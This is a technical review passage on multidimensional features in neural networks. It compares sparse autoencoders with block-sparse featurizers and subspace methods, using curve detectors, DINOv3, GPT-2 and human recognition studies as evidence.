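| Angle θ | cos θ | sin θ | Neuron tuned to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100° | −0.17 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 359° | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0 |

The cosine alone has the same value at 60° and 300°, and any other single direction in this plane also has the same value at pairs of different angles. The neuron's value is sin θ − 0.9, or zero where that is negative. It is active only within about 26° of 90°, and it has the same value at 80° and 100°. Seven such neurons would just cover the circle. Each would respond to a meaningful range of angles, but only the whole set would represent the angle.

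### Features that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates such cases from ordinary pairs of directions. In their terms, a feature assigns one or more numbers to every input on which it is active. A feature with several numbers is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

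- The value of a gives no information about b, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places named in a text.
- The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is constant in one of them. Their example is the breed of a dog, where each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

The angle θ of a curve, represented as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, meets neither condition. If cos θ is 0.6, sin θ must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because the circle stays the same. The second condition fails because no sizeable group of points on the circle lies on a straight line.

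Real features rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. For the first condition, they find the rotation under which a gives the least information about b. For the second, they find the weights v and the shift c for which the largest share of inputs satisfies

|v · f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v · f + c)

where f is the feature's value and ε is a small number such as 0.1. With ten equally common dog breeds, this share is 90%, because the direction for one breed is at zero for the other nine. For angles spread evenly round a circle, it is only about 22%.

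The result depends on the probe images as well as the network. If the images contained only curves facing left or right, one direction would be enough, and nobody would discover the circle.

Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points arranged in a circle. By changing internal values in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use the circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. This is good evidence that networks can use multidimensional features, though it doesn't show how common they are in vision models.

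### Why a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape. A few units can together span the space that contains the shape, or many units can each cover a small region of the shape.

The pressure to use few active units favours dividing a circular feature among many units. Four units, pointing along the positive and negative ends of two axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, but almost every angle requires two of them. Seven units spaced evenly around the circle can represent it with only one active at a time, leaving about 6% of the squared length unexplained. If the penalty for a second active unit is larger than the penalty for that error, training will favour the seven units. Someone who looked at each unit's top images would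 then report seven concepts.

A shape can need more dimensions than the number of values that specify a position on it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, which coils through three dimensions although one number specifies a position along it. A sparse autoencoder covers the helix with separate units for separate stretches, while a block with three coordinates can represent all of it.

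### Switching whole blocks on and off

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single units with blocks, small sets of directions that are active or inactive together. They assume that a representation x is a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes:

x = Σ z_g D_g + noise, summed over the active blocks g

D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g contains the coordinates within the block. For a curve, D_g could span the plane of the circle, and z_g could be the pair (cos θ, sin θ).

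To find the coordinates, they assume that each block is active with probability π, and that an active block's coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. The most probable coordinates are then the ones that minimise

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

λ = σ² × log((1 − π)/π × volume of the ball)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The cost of an active block doesn't depend on where the point lies within it, so a curve at 37° costs no more than one at 0°. The ball's volume grows as R to the power of the block's dimension. With a large radius, a block with more dimensions therefore has to reduce the error by more to be worth using.

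Searching every possible set of blocks would take too long, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The Vanilla version learns separate weights for encoding and decoding, and keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but its directions within a block are at right angles, and it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, apart from one overall scale factor.
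- The Group Lasso version shortens every block's vector by a learned amount and sets a block to zero if nothing is left. Its training also penalises the total length of the vectors.

The invented example below has three blocks with two coordinates each.

| Block | Coordinates | Length | Keep the two longest | Shorten each by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) | 5.0 | (3, −4) | (1.2, −1.6) |
| B | (4.5, 0) | 4.5 | (4.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
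| C | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Block A has the greatest length, so it ranks first, although block B has the largest single coordinate. Because blocks are ranked by length, the choice doesn't depend on how the axes within a block are rotated. The coordinates can also be negative. Setting negative coordinates to zero, as many sparse autoencoders do, would limit a two-dimensional block to a quarter of the circle.

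### Tests on shapes that researchers chose

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then measured how much of each shape's variance a single block could reconstruct.

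The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A calculation that used the true subspaces scored 0.99, so there was little room to improve. A sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though the scoring allowed it to combine as many units as the shape had dimensions. For a circle that means two units, which isn't enough if the autoencoder has divided the circle among seven. Part of the gap therefore comes from information that the autoencoder kept but spread over too many units.

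Adding several shapes together for each data point also improved the score. A competing method, MFA, learns multi-dimensional subspaces but assumes that each point comes from only one of them, and it scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues added together several of the subspaces it had learned for each point, the score rose to 0.88.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the Grassmannian version on similar data and got a lower score.

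| Method | Shapes appear independently | Some shapes tend to appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, units grouped afterwards | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

Grouping an autoencoder's units after training recovers much of the difference when the shapes are independent. It works less well when shapes tend to appear together, because the grouping relies on which units are active together.

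Blocks also split some shapes, though less often than autoencoders did. Over ten training runs, a shape needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach a score of 0.8. When two blocks shared a shape, they usually covered different dimensions of it. Blocks split shapes even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Nobody knows the correct number of active blocks for a real network, and when Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight instead of the correct four, no shape fitted in a single block.

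Preventing overlapping blocks from being active at the same time reduced the splitting and raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In DINOv3 and CLIP, however, most features were still split, and the expected effect appeared only when quite a few blocks were switched off at once.

### The curve detectors

InceptionV1 allows a test on a trained network because researchers had already studied its curve neurons in detail. Those neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover. An earlier study filled most of these gaps with sparse-autoencoder units, but each unit covered only part of the range of angles. Fel and colleagues trained 16-dimensional blocks and found one that stayed active for curves at every angle.

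As they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They divided this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The table shows each harmonic's share of the variance. The last column gives the shares for an invented layer of neurons with evenly spaced preferred angles, each with a bell-shaped response curve that has a standard deviation of 20°.

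| Coordinates | Repeats every | Block | Network's raw response | Invented neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ, sin θ | 360° | 59% | 44% | 43% |
| cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 180° | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| cos 3θ, sin 3θ | 120° | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| cos 4θ, sin 4θ | 90° | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The second harmonic has the same value for curves at 30° and 210°. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve neurons respond at two opposite angles.

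Harmonics can describe any closed loop, including a noisy one, so finding them proves little. To check for noise, Fel and colleagues passed the first harmonic plus random noise of matching strength through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held only about 0.04% of the variance each, so noise doesn't explain the 18% and 12%.

But the last column shows that ordinary tuned neurons would produce nearly the same harmonics as the network's raw response, so the harmonics don't show that the circle is more fundamental than the neurons. A narrow response to one angle contains higher harmonics, just as a short click contains many sound frequencies. The block's advantage is that it represents every angle in one place, including angles that fall between two neurons.

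### How large a block should be

We can't use reconstruction quality to find the right block size, because a larger subspace can always reconstruct at least as well as a smaller one it contains. Fel and colleagues trained their three versions on DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer that represents each small patch of an image with 768 numbers. Reconstruction improved whenever they increased the block size, the number of blocks or the number of active blocks. A single block with 768 dimensions would reconstruct the whole representation without explaining any of it.

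They therefore compared how many bits each method needs to describe a patch to a given accuracy. To choose that accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's values more and more coarsely and measured the effect on later tasks. Performance on image classification and object outlining barely changed as long as the rounded values kept about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to retain 95% of its accuracy.

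With G blocks, k of them active, and N patches in the dataset, the description length is

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(residual) + L(directions) / N

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G.

| Part | What the bits describe | Effect of larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ C(G, k) | Which blocks are active | None, for the same G and k |
| L(coordinates) | Positions within the active blocks | Longer |
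| L(residual) | What the blocks fail to reconstruct | Shorter |
| L(directions) / N | The directions themselves, shared over all patches | Usually slightly longer |

Encoding a coordinate takes about ½ log₂(variance / allowed error) bits, so one whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes about 2 bits. Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which directions are active. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions, 32 of them active, needs about 330 bits to specify the active ones. If the same directions form 4,096 blocks of four, with eight blocks active, specifying the active blocks takes about 81 bits.

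At the 80% accuracy level, the Grassmannian version's description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block. It was shorter than the one-dimensional description for every number of blocks and active blocks tested. The Vanilla version's description was shortest with one to three dimensions, so in some settings a single direction was best. The differences near the minimum were small, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general result that moderately sized blocks shorten the description.

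Even that comparison somewhat favours blocks, because it keeps the number of blocks the same. A code with four-dimensional blocks therefore has four times as many directions as the one-dimensional code it is compared with. The formula includes a penalty for the extra directions and coordinates, but it would be fairer to compare codes with the same total number of directions.

### How many dimensions a block uses

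A block can also leave some of its dimensions nearly unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is roughly the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. In DINOv3, the average stable rank stayed near three even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that this may be because photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world, though they wouldn't call the number "a final answer".

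The number of dimensions depends heavily on the measure. In the curve block, the first harmonic holds 59% of the variance. If its two coordinates share this equally, each holds 29.5%, and the stable rank is 100 / 29.5, or about 3.4. But the first three harmonics alone need six dimensions. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak dimensions, is nearly seven for the same block.

The same disagreement appears in DINOv3. By effective rank, the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions used 60% to 66% of the 16 dimensions, or about ten, while the Group Lasso version used fewer than three. So a typical block in the first two versions has about three strong dimensions and several weaker ones. It is unclear whether the weaker ones are part of the concept or just help reduce the reconstruction error.

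A three-dimensional block also doesn't necessarily contain a three-dimensional feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had each merged up to three unrelated lines. Such a block is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, although its stable rank could still be three. Splitting a six-dimensional feature between two blocks causes the opposite error, because it then looks like two three-dimensional features.

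Jerpelea and Ananthram tried letting blocks have different sizes, but features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) instead start with blocks of equal size and add a penalty that shrinks dimensions a block doesn't need. They prove that, under their assumptions, one sufficiently large block can contain a whole feature.

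A larger block is therefore not always easier to explain. Beyond a few dimensions, its description takes more bits again, and the block could merge more unrelated features. A short description also doesn't guarantee a clear meaning. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce the decisions of a ResNet-18 that sorts scenes into 16 categories. Using only labelled objects and parts, such as "bed" and "sky", they reproduced 46.2% of its decisions, compared with 78.0% for a classifier that could use all the network's final values. Adding eight unlabelled dimensions was enough to complete the explanation. Pictures suggested that some of these dimensions related to bowling alleys or castle-like buildings, but the subspace as a whole had no name.

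### Reading a block

The length of a block's coordinate vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates show which variant it is. For instance, one DINOv3 block responds to both cabbages and cauliflowers, and its coordinates change gradually from leaves to florets. A list of words from the top images might include both vegetables but would not show this gradual change.

The coordinates are harder to name, because a subspace has no preferred axes. For example, measuring a curve's angle from 45° instead of 0° changes both coordinates of every curve but leaves the circle unchanged. Fel and colleagues use principal components as axes and show the first three as red, green and blue on the image. This is a reasonable way to draw a block, but an axis with high variance needn't correspond to anything people would name. If angles are spread evenly round a circle, all axes have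 the same variance, so principal components give no reason to choose one over another.

To test whether blocks match physical properties, they also rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks that changed with the light. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded on all 12 models, so they don't depend on a particular shape. But the length of the sunlight block's vector, a single number, was enough to track the true brightness. The result is therefore good evidence that the block has a clear meaning, but weaker evidence that the meaning needs several dimensions.

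In another test, Fel and colleagues searched for the single block that best detected each ImageNet class. Blocks did better than sparse-autoencoder units, and the advantage grew with block size. But the test used labels to fit the best direction within each block, so larger blocks had more weights to adjust. Some of the advantage would probably disappear if the test used only the length of each block's vector.

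Changing a block's coordinates can also change what a network produces. One block found in SDXL, a text-to-image model, represents pretzels, and setting its coordinates to different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids. The paper supports this with example images instead of a measured comparison with single directions.

### Subspaces that people had to recognise

A study of subspaces in a ResNet-50 did include people. Its starting point was a method by Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, which uses the vector of 2,048 numbers at each position of the last convolutional layer, before the averaging. The method works as follows:

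1. Express each vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible.
2. Group vectors that help to reconstruct one another, since these probably lie in the same subspace.
3. Find the principal components of each group, and use the main ones as the directions of a concept.

Vielhaben and colleagues divide the linear classifier's score for a class into one part for each concept and one for the remainder. For a photograph of a police van, two concepts related to windows and painted markings contributed most, and others seemed to match the blue lights, tyres and a building.

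The parts add up exactly to the score, apart from a constant, but they would do so for almost any choice of subspaces, because the last part contains the remainder. The more informative number is the share of the classifier's squared weights that lies within the concepts:

completeness = 1 − ‖weights outside all concepts‖² / ‖all weights‖²

This score also needs to be judged against the number of dimensions used, because randomly chosen directions that span 1,024 of the 2,048 dimensions would reach 50% on average. Vielhaben and colleagues needed fewer multi-dimensional concepts than single directions to reach a given completeness, partly because each concept contains several directions. Fel and colleagues object that the method assigns each position to one subspace, whereas a position could contain several concepts added together.

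In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognise such concepts. Their version, HU-MCD, divides each photograph into regions with SAM, a model trained to outline objects and parts, then finds subspaces for these regions. They compared it with MCD and ACE, an older method that divides photographs into simpler regions and groups similar ones.

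Each of 41 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, along with five sets of example images, and was asked to choose the set that matched. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Recognised and given a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
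| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but had trouble telling them apart, because several concepts for the same class looked alike. For a golden retriever, a person might recognise "dog" in several sets and still not know which one to choose.

MCD and HU-MCD both use multi-dimensional subspaces, so using subspaces can't account for the large difference between the two methods. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the difference to the outlines from SAM. The study didn't test the same outlines with single directions, so it doesn't show what the subspaces contribute. It also covered only ten ImageNet classes, which are fairly easy to tell apart.

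### Dividing up the whole representation

Only a few blocks from a large collection are active at a time. Huang and Hahn instead divide the whole representation into subspaces at right angles to one another, so every input has a position in each. They rotate the representation and divide its coordinates into groups, then adjust the rotation to minimise the distance, within each group, between each point and its nearest neighbour.

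In a three-dimensional example, a horizontal plane represents colour with three directions, one each for red, green and blue, and the vertical axis represents size. If each object has one colour, the points in the horizontal plane lie on three lines, and each point has close neighbours. If a group instead combines one horizontal axis with the vertical one, the points spread over an area and lie farther apart. Minimising the distances between neighbouring points therefore favours the division into colour and size. During training, the method also merges two subspaces if one still gives too much information about the other.

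Huang and Hahn tested this on GPT-2, where earlier research had identified some of the information the model uses in particular tasks. They replaced one subspace's values with values from another input and measured the effect on the answer. They then scored how concentrated the effect was, with 0 meaning it was spread evenly over the subspaces and values near 1 meaning it was concentrated in one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of similar sparse-autoencoder directions and 0.21 for random divisions.

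Different subspaces represented the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. But some small subspaces had no clear interpretation, and every subspace started with at least 32 dimensions. In a larger model, a subspace that affected how the model recalled facts had 256 dimensions.

These numbers are far above the three dimensions of a typical DINOv3 block because a subspace for the current word has to represent thousands of possible words, while a block represents variants of one concept. So the number of dimensions per concept depends partly on whether "colour" or "red" counts as the concept.

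### From patches to whole photographs

Every method in this section assumes a structure and finds the best fit to it, so block methods return blocks even if the representation has a different shape. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose one such shape for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Their working hypothesis, which they say has preliminary support, is that each patch combines mixtures of a few landmarks, for example a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept is then a bounded region near a landmark. A block could contain that region but wouldn't show where it ends, because the block's directions extend without limit.

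The shorter descriptions in DINOv3 are evidence that blocks fit better than single directions, but not that blocks fit better than every other shape. The Fourier noise test for the curve block is more specific, because random data could have failed that test.

The layers behind the figure of less than 20% also differ from DINOv3's patches because they average over positions, which can remove the information that a block is meant to preserve. If a photograph contains one curve at 30° and another at 210°, their first harmonics are opposite and cancel in the average, while their second harmonics are identical and remain. The average then shows the line along which the curves face, but not that they face opposite ways.

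A block trained on patches may therefore have no clear counterpart among the 2,048 final numbers of a ResNet-50. Vielhaben and colleagues worked with the same kind of layer but found their subspaces before averaging. For a direct comparison, researchers would train blocks on the averaged values of the networks that Kalibhat and colleagues studied, then ask people to predict how a block would respond to new photographs, including ones that activate it only moderately.
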